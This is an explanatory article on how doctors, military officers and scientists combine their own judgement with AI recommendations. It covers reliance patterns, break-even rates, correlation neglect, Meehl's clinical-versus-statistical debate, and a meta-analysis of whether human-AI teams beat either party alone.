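# Human-AI decision support in medicine, the military and science

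## What does it mean for a professional to check an AI recommendation?

In decision support, a person makes a decision with the help of an AI system's output. The output can be a diagnosis, a ranking, a forecast or written advice. The system can be anything from a formula with a few inputs to a large language model (an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and write in ordinary language). A joint decision is a final decision that a person reaches after seeing an AI output or after using one to check their own view. Doctors, military staff and scientists increasingly make joint decisions. What checking involves depends a good deal on the job, as three invented cases show.

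A radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and finds nothing worrying. She then turns on a computer program's marks, which show a box around a pale patch and a score of 82 out of 100. She had noticed the patch and taken it for a scar, because the patient's file mentions an operation there two years ago. The program analyzes only the image, not the file. She can call the patient back for more tests or clear her.

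A program has ranked twelve buildings for a targeting officer by the likelihood that each hides a rocket launcher. He has no opinion yet about any of them. The top entry comes with a score and two satellite images, and he has twenty minutes. He could ask for a drone to fly over the building, but that would take most of the time.

A chemist wants to know which of 300 compounds will block an enzyme. The compound her model ranks highest is one she would have rejected, because its shape looks wrong to her. A three-week experiment would show whether it blocks the enzyme.

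Each of them can follow the recommendation or override it, but they have different ways to check it. The chemist can run the experiment. The radiologist formed her own judgement before she saw the box, and she knows a fact that the program lacks. The officer has nothing comparable unless he sends the drone. If he reads the list and approves the top entry because it seems plausible, his approval adds little to the program's score, since nearly everything he judged it by came from the program. A check is useful only when the person brings to it a judgement, information or a test that did not come from the recommendation.

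The radiologist forms a judgement before she sees the AI's output (human-first), while the officer sees the output first and may or may not then form a judgement of his own (AI-first).

### Where the AI comes in

The same mammography program could take four different places in the radiologist's work, and each leaves her different errors to catch.

An AI program can be the first reader, marking every scan before the radiologist sees it. She starts from those marks and has the chance to correct any errors, but she never learns what she would have thought without them.

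The AI can give a second opinion, as in the case above. Researchers often study this arrangement as a "judge-advisor system". *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes a version in which the human judge decides alone, then receives the AI's advice and decides again.

An AI program can run in the background while a radiologist reads scans, alerting her only when she clears a scan that it scores as suspicious. She sees no output for most of the day. If she and the program both miss a tumour, no alert appears, and she may well take that as confirmation that the scan is clear.

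The program can also act as a sorter. It scores the scans before anyone looks at them, sends those above a certain score to her and clears the rest. She never sees the cleared scans, so she cannot override those decisions. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) distinguish delegation, where only one party produces the final judgement on a case, from combining two judgements on the same case. Clearing scans without human review is delegation. In milder versions, the program only changes the order of the queue and a person still reads everything. The officer's list looks like one of these, but if he has time for only three buildings, the ranking has in effect removed the other nine.

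### Two kinds of error

Sensitivity is the share of cases with a condition that a reader, human or machine, flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the reader clears.

Suppose that 1,000 women have a mammogram and 10 of them have cancer. The program marks 9 of the 10, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also marks 99 of the 990 women without cancer and leaves 891 unmarked, so its specificity is 90% too. The radiologist then has 108 marked scans, 9 of which show cancer. To be right about every marked scan, she would have to override the program on 99 of them, or 11 in every 12. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that she distrusts the program too much.

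Overall accuracy can mislead even more. The program is right about 900 of the 1,000 women, but a program that marked nobody would be right about 990 and miss every cancer. Most systems also let users trade one kind of error for the other. If they lower the threshold for marking a scan, the program finds more cancers but raises more false alarms. How much of either to accept depends on the setting, since a false alarm means a worried patient and another appointment for the radiologist but may mean a strike on the wrong building for the officer.

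### Better than whom?

Augmentation means that the joint decision is better than the human's alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that it is better than both the human's alone and the AI's alone. Campagner and colleagues write synergy as two inequalities:

Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X)

X is the truth, H the human's judgement, A the AI's output and F the final decision. The first inequality by itself is augmentation.

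The difference matters because a study can report a large benefit from AI in a task where the human made the result worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69% and the AI alone 73%. The gain of 14 percentage points over people alone is augmentation, but the combination was less accurate than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy.

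We need the AI-alone figure to tell which of these two situations the hotel result belongs to. If the AI had scored 60% alone, the same 55% and 69% would have meant synergy. So a study that compares only doctors with AI and doctors without it cannot show synergy, however large the gain. The AI-alone figure must also come from the same cases and use the same measure, because otherwise the scores may differ only because one test was easier.

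Augmentation can still be the right thing to look for. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that legal, ethical or safety reasons may rule out full automation, which leaves the human alone as the realistic alternative. A hospital that is not allowed to let software clear patients by itself gains from a 14-point improvement, even if the software would have done better alone.

### The eight reliance patterns

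Averages like these don't show what happened on each case. A yes-or-no decision can follow eight patterns, because the person's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision can each be right or wrong. Overreliance is following wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring correct AI advice. The table sorts the eight patterns by these definitions. Its last column gives counts that Campagner and colleagues report from a human-first study in which 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI system.

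| First human judgement | AI output | Final decision | Type of reliance | Decisions in the knee study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | 82 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | 238 |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | 46 |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | 21 |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | 202 |
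| right | right | wrong | underreliance | 11 |
| right | right | right | appropriate | 947 |

By this count there were 103 cases of overreliance. In 82 of them, however, the radiologist had made the same mistake before the AI gave any advice. Only in the other 21 did the radiologist give up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. Casolin and colleagues object to the traditional way of scoring reliance because, without a record of the first judgement, nobody can separate the influence of the advice from what the person would have done anyway. AI-first studies have no first judgement to record, so they cannot separate the two in individual cases.

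Several researchers therefore measure reliance only where the person and the AI disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats reliance as impossible to infer when the person's first decision matches the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that decision-makers choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. In the knee study, the radiologists and the AI disagreed 507 times, and the radiologists went with the AI 67 of those times (13%).

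That figure is low, but it doesn't show whether they picked the right 67. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Casolin and colleagues measure this with two ratios from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. The first is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switched to correct advice. For the radiologists, this was 46 out of 284, or 16%. The second is the share in which a person who started out right held firm against wrong advice, which was 202 out of 223, or 91%. The radiologists usually resisted wrong advice but rarely used correct advice to fix their own mistakes. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77%, while the AI alone had 80%, so there was slight augmentation but no synergy. The AI was simulated, so these numbers are more useful for showing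 how the ratios work than how radiologists treat any real product.

Error overlap is the degree to which the human and the AI are wrong on the same cases (83 in this table). Comparing the two answers cannot expose these errors. The break-even rate is the share of disagreements that a person must settle correctly for the joint decisions to be as accurate as those of the better party alone. The AI was right in 56% of the disagreements, so the radiologists had to settle 56% correctly to break even, ignoring the few cases in which they abandoned an answer they shared with the AI. They settled 49% correctly.

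Overreliance and underreliance describe single decisions. Automation bias is a tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion is a tendency to give it less. A single case of overreliance or underreliance does not prove that someone has the corresponding tendency. For example, someone who sensibly follows a system that is right 95% of the time will sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

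### Meehl and the broken leg

The question of when to trust a person over a formula is older than AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a patient would improve after shock therapy. In the clinical method, a specialist weighs the facts in their head. In the statistical method, a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table of past rates, combines them.

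About 20 comparisons existed by then. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the statistical method did as well or better in every one, if one corrects a study that Meehl had wrongly scored for the clinicians. The earliest dated from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted the fate of 3,000 Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. By 1996 Grove had collected 136 studies: 64 favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the clinician. Meehl was reviewing his own thesis, but a separate team found much the same in 2006. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision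 Making*, reports that 52% of the 48 predictions this team compiled favoured statistical methods and 10% favoured clinical judgement.

Recht argues that the way the comparison is set up nearly guarantees the result. Meehl's problems have few possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a score averaged over many cases. Suppose that 100 patients have identical recorded data and that 70 of them will improve. A rule that predicts improvement for all of them gets 70 right. A clinician who predicts improvement for 70 and failure for 30, with only the recorded data to go on, will on average get 58 right (49 of the improvers and 9 of the others). No method that uses only those data can be expected to beat the rule, so a clinician needs other information to do better.

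Meehl gave an example of this. A professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so the table gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. If he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows that will put the chance near zero and will be right to ignore the table. The radiologist's knowledge of the old operation is the same kind of information as knowledge of the broken leg.

Meehl accepted that such cases exist, but he pointed out that people who say "this one is different" can be wrong, and that one can count how often they are right. Recht quotes his conclusion that "always the actuary will have the final word." The evidence is fairly discouraging for clinicians. In most of the 136 studies, they had all the information used in the formula and more. In one study from 1943, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test scores, a personality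 inventory and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men. If some of those students were exceptions to the equation, the counsellors either missed them or saw exceptions too often.

Still, comparing clinicians with a formula does not test how well a clinician does when she sees the formula's answer and departs from it only for a good reason. Grove and Meehl criticised colleagues who said they simply used both methods, since someone still has to turn the facts into one prediction. That criticism is fair when using both is a vague habit, but it is less convincing against a procedure that records the first judgement, the advice and the final decision, because one can then count and score the exceptions, as Meehl wanted.

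The number of broken-leg cases, in which the professional knows a relevant fact that the machine lacks, also depends on what data the machine can process. In 1954, a person had to convert a patient's history into numbers before a formula could use it. Recht notes that large language models can now process electronic health records. The radiologist who knows about an operation from the patient's file therefore has an advantage over the program only while the program is given just the image.

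## When can two imperfect judges do better than the better one?

A person who works with an AI can turn some of its wrong answers into right ones and some of its right answers into wrong ones. On every other case, the final decision scores the same as the AI's output would have. The difference in accuracy between the joint decisions and the AI alone is therefore

Pr(F = X) − Pr(A = X) = Pr(A wrong, F right) − Pr(A right, F wrong)

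where, as before, X is the truth, A the AI's output and F the final decision. This holds for any joint decision, however the person arrived at it. Replacing A with H, the human's own judgement, gives the difference from the human alone. Synergy means that both differences are above zero.

### The break-even rate

Suppose an AI is right on 90 of every 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor on 80. The table shows how their answers line up if their errors are independent, meaning that the doctor is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the AI is. It also shows how they line up if the errors overlap more, with both wrong on 7 cases instead of 2.

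| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | More error overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 77 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 13 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 7 |
| Disagreements | 26 | 16 |
| Highest possible joint accuracy | 98% | 93% |
| Break-even rate | 18/26 = 69% | 13/16 = 81% |

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the doctor and the AI disagree only when exactly one of them is right. If the doctor keeps every answer they share, she cannot fix their shared mistakes, which limits how high she can score. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right answer in 72 cases and disagree in 26. Siding with the AI in all 26 would get her 18 more right, matching the AI's score of 90. To beat the AI, she has to get more than 18 of the 26 right.

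In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right. If she overrides the AI 10 times and is right on 6 of them, she gains six cases, loses four and ends up with 92 correct. This is hard because she is right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements (31%), so overriding at random would mostly produce mistakes. When their errors overlap more, she is right in only 3 of 16 (19%).

The general formula is

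break-even rate = 1/2 + (gap in accuracy) / (2 × share of disagreements)

When two parties are equally accurate, the break-even rate is one half, so any ability to tell which of them is right produces synergy. A wider gap in accuracy raises the rate. More overlap in their errors also raises it, because they disagree less often and, for the same gap, the more accurate party is right in a larger share of those disagreements. If the doctor were also wrong on all 10 cases the AI got wrong, every override would be an error and synergy would be impossible.

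When a question has more than two possible answers, a doctor and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. Choosing between their diagnoses then doesn't help, although the disagreement may lead the doctor to think of a third.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If the doctor and the AI can both express how strong their evidence is, the doctor can combine it using Bayes' rule instead of just choosing between their two answers. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is among people with the disease than among people without it. If the doctor's finding has a ratio of 4 and the AI's has a ratio of 9, the odds become (1 × 4 × 9) to 9, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

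Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two findings are independent once we know whether the patient has the disease. Suppose the AI's output already takes the doctor's finding into account. Its ratio of 9 then covers all the evidence, so the odds are 9 to 9 and the probability of disease is 50%. A doctor who still multiplies by 4 has counted her own finding twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

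A second judge can add a lot when its evidence is independent of the first's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, but two independent flags mean an 83.1% chance. If both flags came from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second would add almost nothing, and a doctor who treated it as independent confirmation would be badly overconfident.

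Amin and colleagues split the benefit of AI advice into the value of its new information and a penalty for using that information badly. The advice makes a person's judgments worse when the penalty exceeds the value. To see when this happens, they model a person and an AI that each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging some of the clues in a large common pool. The more clues each has, the higher its precision (one divided by the variance of its error). The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, so a higher λ tends to mean more shared errors.

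Someone who knew exactly which clues were shared would always gain from the AI. The person with correlation neglect knows how precise each source is but treats the two as independent. Her expected squared error is

1/T + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/T², with T = τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>

Here τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub> are the precision of the human and the AI, and τ<sub>0</sub> is the precision of what anyone would believe without clues. The second term is the loss from overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. When λ is below one half, AI advice always improves on the human alone. Above one half, it helps only if τ<sub>A</sub> is greater than (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)(2λ − 1). Synergy is possible only when λ is below 1/2 + τ<sub>H</sub>/(2(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)).

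The table applies these formulas to three levels of overlap that Amin and colleagues plot, with τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> both set to 1. The last three columns show the AI's precision as a multiple of the human's.

| Overlap λ | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | up to 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
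| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm, a somewhat better one produces synergy, and one only slightly better than the human should work alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best option as AI improves, but this assumes that people never learn to correct for the overlap. They also argue that λ stays roughly constant as AI improves if it keeps using the same kinds of data. New kinds of data can change λ. If the mammography program were given the patient's file, it would have more clues, but the radiologist would already know many of them.

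*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that people who overlook how much an AI's information overlaps with their own can sometimes decide better by giving the AI less weight than its accuracy warrants. More trust helps them use the AI's new information, but it also makes them double-count more of what they already know. Giving the AI less weight helps when it is weak and mostly repeats what the person knows, so what looks like algorithm aversion can be useful in such cases.

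The model assumes that the imperfect human knows the precision of both sources exactly, but few real users know either. The double-counting is more realistic, and Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people, including radiologists, made this mistake.

### Correcting each other's errors

Campagner and colleagues look only at who was right before and after the advice, and make no assumptions about how people weigh evidence. They start by assuming that the human's and the AI's answers are independent given the truth, and that each party is right more than half the time, both on cases with the condition and on cases without it. But their main result needs only what they call agreement, meaning that if the human and the AI give the same answer, that answer becomes the final decision.

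They then define two conditions. Human correction means that when the final decision follows the human over the AI, the human is right more often than wrong. Algorithmic correction is the same condition for decisions that follow the AI over the human. Given agreement, synergy occurs if and only if both conditions hold. This follows from the identity at the start of the section. With shared answers left alone, the team gains on the AI only when the human keeps a right answer against wrong advice, and loses only when the human keeps a wrong answer against right advice. Human correction means that these gains outnumber the losses.

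If the AI is more accurate than the human, human correction is enough for synergy, meaning a joint decision that beats both, because any decision that beats the AI also beats the human. Algorithmic correction is enough if the human is more accurate. However, people sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI. Synergy then requires the net gain from each kind of correction to exceed the net loss from abandoning shared answers.

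Campagner and colleagues check these conditions on seven sets of clinical data, all from human-first studies. The two studies from 2022 used real AI tools, and the others used simulated ones. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published counts, show the break-even rate and the share of disagreements that the clinicians settled correctly.

| Task and year of the original study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Joint | Break-even | Settled correctly |
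|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI (2023) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 56% | 49% |
| Heart traces, ECG (2023) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 55% |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos (2025) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 68% | 52% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel (2025) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 57% | 56% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity (2025) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 58% |
| Colorectal lesions on video (2022) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 69% |
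| Spinal fractures on X-ray (2022) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 86% |

The joint decisions beat the clinicians alone in all seven studies, but only the last three show synergy. Algorithmic correction held in all seven, while human correction failed in the four without synergy.

The colitis study shows that people can reach synergy without using advice very well. When the clinicians started out wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its advice only 34% of the time (174 of 519). They made up for it by resisting the AI's advice 78% of the time when they started out right and the AI was wrong (494 of 635).

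The clinicians were more accurate than the AI in the three studies with synergy and less accurate in the four without it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI advantage leads people to rely on the system and stop catching its mistakes.

The counts don't fit this explanation very well. Across the four studies, clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice 169 times, but they rejected right advice and kept a wrong answer 1,339 times. They kept their own answer in 74% of disagreements, and 57% of those decisions were mistakes, so they were overriding the AI too often. The break-even rate is a simpler explanation. When the AI is much more accurate than the person, it is right in most disagreements, so even people who rely on it very little will struggle to make more good overrides than bad ones. Seven studies with different tasks, staff and AI systems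 are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, because in all seven studies clinicians and AI were wrong together more often than independent errors would predict. They were both wrong on 13.0% of decisions about colorectal lesions, compared with an expected 6.3%, and on 10.3% in the small-bowel study, compared with 4.3%. The spinal X-ray study came closest to independence (4.9% compared with 4.7%) and had the largest gain, but it has only 288 decisions. Seven readers judging twelve images once each would have made only 84. The knee and ECG counts are also too high for the numbers of readers and images that Campagner and colleagues describe, so we should treat the figures from these three studies with some caution.

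Error overlap is also a problem outside medicine. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, across a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, current models' errors don't naturally differ enough from people's for the two together to outperform the better one. Prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

### Rules that cannot guarantee synergy

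Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that under their assumptions, combining two judgements with fixed weights, such as equal weight for the doctor and the AI, cannot do better than the better judge alone. In one of their examples, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. If the joint error is a fixed weighted average of these two numbers, it can't be lower than 0.5.

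The weights given to the doctor and the algorithm have to change with the type of case. Suppose that on half of the records the doctor is off by 1.15 and the algorithm by 0.2, while on the other half the doctor is off by 0.35 and the algorithm by 0.8. If the doctor gets a weight of 25% where she is weak and 75% where she is strong, the average error falls to 0.45, compared with 0.75 for the doctor alone and 0.5 for the algorithm alone. This requires knowing which type each record belongs to. Donahue and colleagues also prove that the combination can't beat the better party if that party is at least as good as the other on every type of case. Both can still find the same cases hard, as long as one struggles much more than the other.

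This kind of synergy leaves some patients worse off. On the records where the doctor was strong, her average error rose from 0.35 to 0.46 when she used the algorithm. Donahue and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, when a human and an algorithm achieve synergy, at least one type of case must do no better than it would with the human alone.

These proofs assume that on each type of case, the joint error lies between the human's and the algorithm's. This assumption often fails when people average numbers. If a doctor's estimate is one grade too high and the algorithm's is one grade too low, the average is right. The model by Amin and colleagues allows synergy, even though its human uses fixed weights, because errors can partly cancel in this way.

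Another option is to use each party's confidence about the case at hand. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that this isn't safe either, even if both parties are calibrated. A party is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 60% of the cases it rates at 60% turn out to be positive. The example below uses the method of the paper's proof, with 64 patients and two perfectly calibrated parties.

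| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 10% | ill |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | healthy |
| 27 | 0% | 10% | healthy |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | ill |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | healthy |
| 27 | 10% | 0% | healthy |

Working alone, the doctor and the AI each make 5 mistakes if they flag every patient they rate as more than 50% likely to be ill. Following whichever is more confident about each patient clears all 64, including the 6 who are ill, and so does averaging the two probabilities. Both rules fail because, in this example, every patient rated 60% by one and 10% by the other is ill, a pattern that neither set of probabilities shows on its own.

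Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for combining two parties' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no answers can do worse than the less accurate party, unless it in effect always follows the same party. This applies even to rules that use a probability for every case, although Campagner and colleagues describe it as a limit on rules that use only overall accuracy. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also covers only yes-or-no decisions scored by the number of mistakes.

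The one exception is that a rule can safely follow one party by default and let the other override it when the other is completely certain. Meehl's broken-leg case is close to this, but the theorem requires certainty that is never wrong, and people are sometimes wrong when they feel certain.

Peng and colleagues suggest that a combination otherwise needs either independent predictions or data on how the two parties behave together. A clinic that had kept records of the patients in the table would have learned to flag those with one estimate of 60% and another of 10%.

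### Learning how two judges fit together

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical model that uses cases with known answers to estimate how accurate each judge is and how closely the judges' confidence is correlated. In the study, 145 people sorted 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks (AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19) sorted the same photographs.

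The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, so pairing a person with a network had more potential to improve accuracy than pairing two people or two networks. On the most distorted photographs, combining only the answers of a person and a network gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's confidence ratings, which are easy to collect, raised this to 68.6%. Also adding the network's confidence and a model of each party's typical errors raised it to 74.8%.

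Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person and a network together beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. They found it only within a fairly narrow range of differences in accuracy between the person and the network. Less correlation between the two would widen that range, but a large enough gap in accuracy would rule out complementarity even with no correlation. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018) found a similar limit for human readers. Their pooled judgements of spinal images were more accurate than the best reader's when the readers were about equally good, but less accurate when their skill differed too much.

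In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, a program combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whether to trust a network. The networks are also old, and more accurate ones could fall outside the range in which adding a person helps, unless the people have information the networks lack.

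## What do the experiments show on average?

In the photograph experiment, a program combined the answers. More often, a person sees the AI's output and makes the final decision. By 2023, researchers had run enough experiments of this kind to average the results. The 2024 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, the source of the hotel and bird examples, is a meta-analysis, meaning it pools the results of many other studies.

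A search of three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 returned 5,126. To qualify, a paper had to report an original experiment in English, give the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and show how much participants' scores varied. The 74 papers that qualified describe 106 experiments, which produced 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored it in several ways.

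An effect size puts results from different scales, such as accuracy and ratings of quality, into a common unit. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). Hedges' g also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 percentage points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

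### The average result

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23), so there was no synergy on average. The table shows how the second figure varied. Positive numbers mean synergy.

| Group | Effect sizes | g against the better party | 95% confidence interval |
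|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
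| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

The baseline is whichever party did better in each experiment. An organization can match it only if it knows in advance which party will do better. When the baseline is instead the AI alone in every experiment, people and AI together did slightly better on average (g = 0.30), although the confidence interval just includes zero. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, but they found no such signs for synergy.

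Participants in decision tasks chose from a set of options or gave a number, while those in creation tasks produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. The average for creation tasks could be a chance result, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in.

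Part of the difference between creation and decision tasks may come from whether people or the AI performed better alone. In creation tasks, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.52 and the AI alone by 1.07, which suggests that the AI was usually weaker than the people. In decision tasks, they beat people alone by 0.65 and the AI alone by 0.22, which suggests that the AI was usually stronger.

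### Does the better judge know when to trust the other?

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that the large gap between 0.46 and −0.54 arises because people who outperform an AI are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. Malone suggests this explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

The hotel and bird tasks allow a rough test. The AI was right 73% of the time in both, but people alone scored 55% on the hotel reviews and 81% on the birds. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, and they kept their answer whenever the AI agreed, the AI would be right and people wrong on about 33 of every 100 reviews. People scored 14 points higher with the AI than alone, which they could have achieved by accepting its advice in 43% of those cases and never following wrong advice. If they did follow some wrong advice, they must have accepted more than 43% of the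 correct advice, but their acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice would differ by less than 43 points.

With the birds, only the AI would be right about 14 of every 100 images, yet people gained 9 points. To do so, they must have accepted at least 65% of the correct advice they needed, and that rate must have been at least 65 points higher than the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. On these assumptions, people were much better at telling good advice from bad with the birds than with the reviews, as the hypothesis predicts. However, checking a suggested label against a photograph may also be easier than checking whether a review is fake.

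The hypothesis isn't needed to explain the average pattern, though. In the earlier example, an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases and a doctor on 80, with independent errors. If she accepts half of the AI's correct advice when she is wrong and a fifth of its incorrect advice when she is right, she corrects 9 of her mistakes and adds 1.6 new ones. She ends up with 87.4 right, which is below the AI's 90. If their accuracies are swapped and her acceptance rates stay the same, she corrects 4 mistakes, adds 3.6 and ends up with 90.4, just above her own 90. Only the second case produces synergy, although she is no better at judging advice than in the first.

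This happens because she mostly keeps her own answers, which helps only when she is more accurate than the AI. The clinicians described earlier also mostly kept their own answers. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice was small, at about 11 percentage points in the colitis study, where they were more accurate than the AI, and about 7 in the knee study, where they were less accurate.

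If the better judge does know when to trust the other, an AI that outperforms people should sometimes decide who handles a case. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) in which the AI classified an image when it estimated that its confidence would be higher than a person's, and passed the rest to people. People alone scored 67%, the AI alone 75% and the combination 84%. A single experiment isn't conclusive, but this one shows that synergy is possible when the AI outperforms people.

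### Explanations and confidence scores

Showing people an AI's explanation or confidence score made no significant difference on average, although many researchers had hoped it would help people use the AI's advice better. One reason may be that the meta-analysis records only whether an explanation or a confidence score was present, so it groups useful ones with useless ones.

A confidence score helps only if it tends to be higher when the AI is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often the joint decisions beat both the human alone and the AI alone, and the wider the margin. An average over all confidence displays does not show this difference.

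People may need to find out when an AI is wrong before its explanations become useful. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analyzed the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, the average g was −0.31. With both, it was 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

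The evidence for this is thin. Only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Still, the result is a reason to doubt Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and confidence scores.

### Limits of the average

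The results varied widely. For synergy, 97.7% of the variation between effect sizes came from differences in the true effects rather than chance differences between samples of participants. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.1, so if they follow a bell curve, most lie between −2.4 and 1.9. Among the 315 effect sizes for decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive, so a negative average does not mean that synergy is rare.

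Many of the participants were not professionals. Of the 370 effect sizes, 164 came from experiments with crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. These averaged −0.29, compared with −0.14 for the rest, but the intervals overlap widely. The average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

The researchers also chose the tasks, which may not resemble the work people do with AI. A single accuracy score can hide the severity of errors, which is what matters most in a hospital. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy there might still be worth having if she prevents a few disastrous errors.

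In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly describe that way of working. Only three experiments, including Hemmer's, divided the task into fixed parts for the human and the AI. In another of the three, physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess patients, and the combined system was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. These scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries that people wrote alone. The average effect across the three experiments was 0.22, but the interval of −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to support any conclusion.

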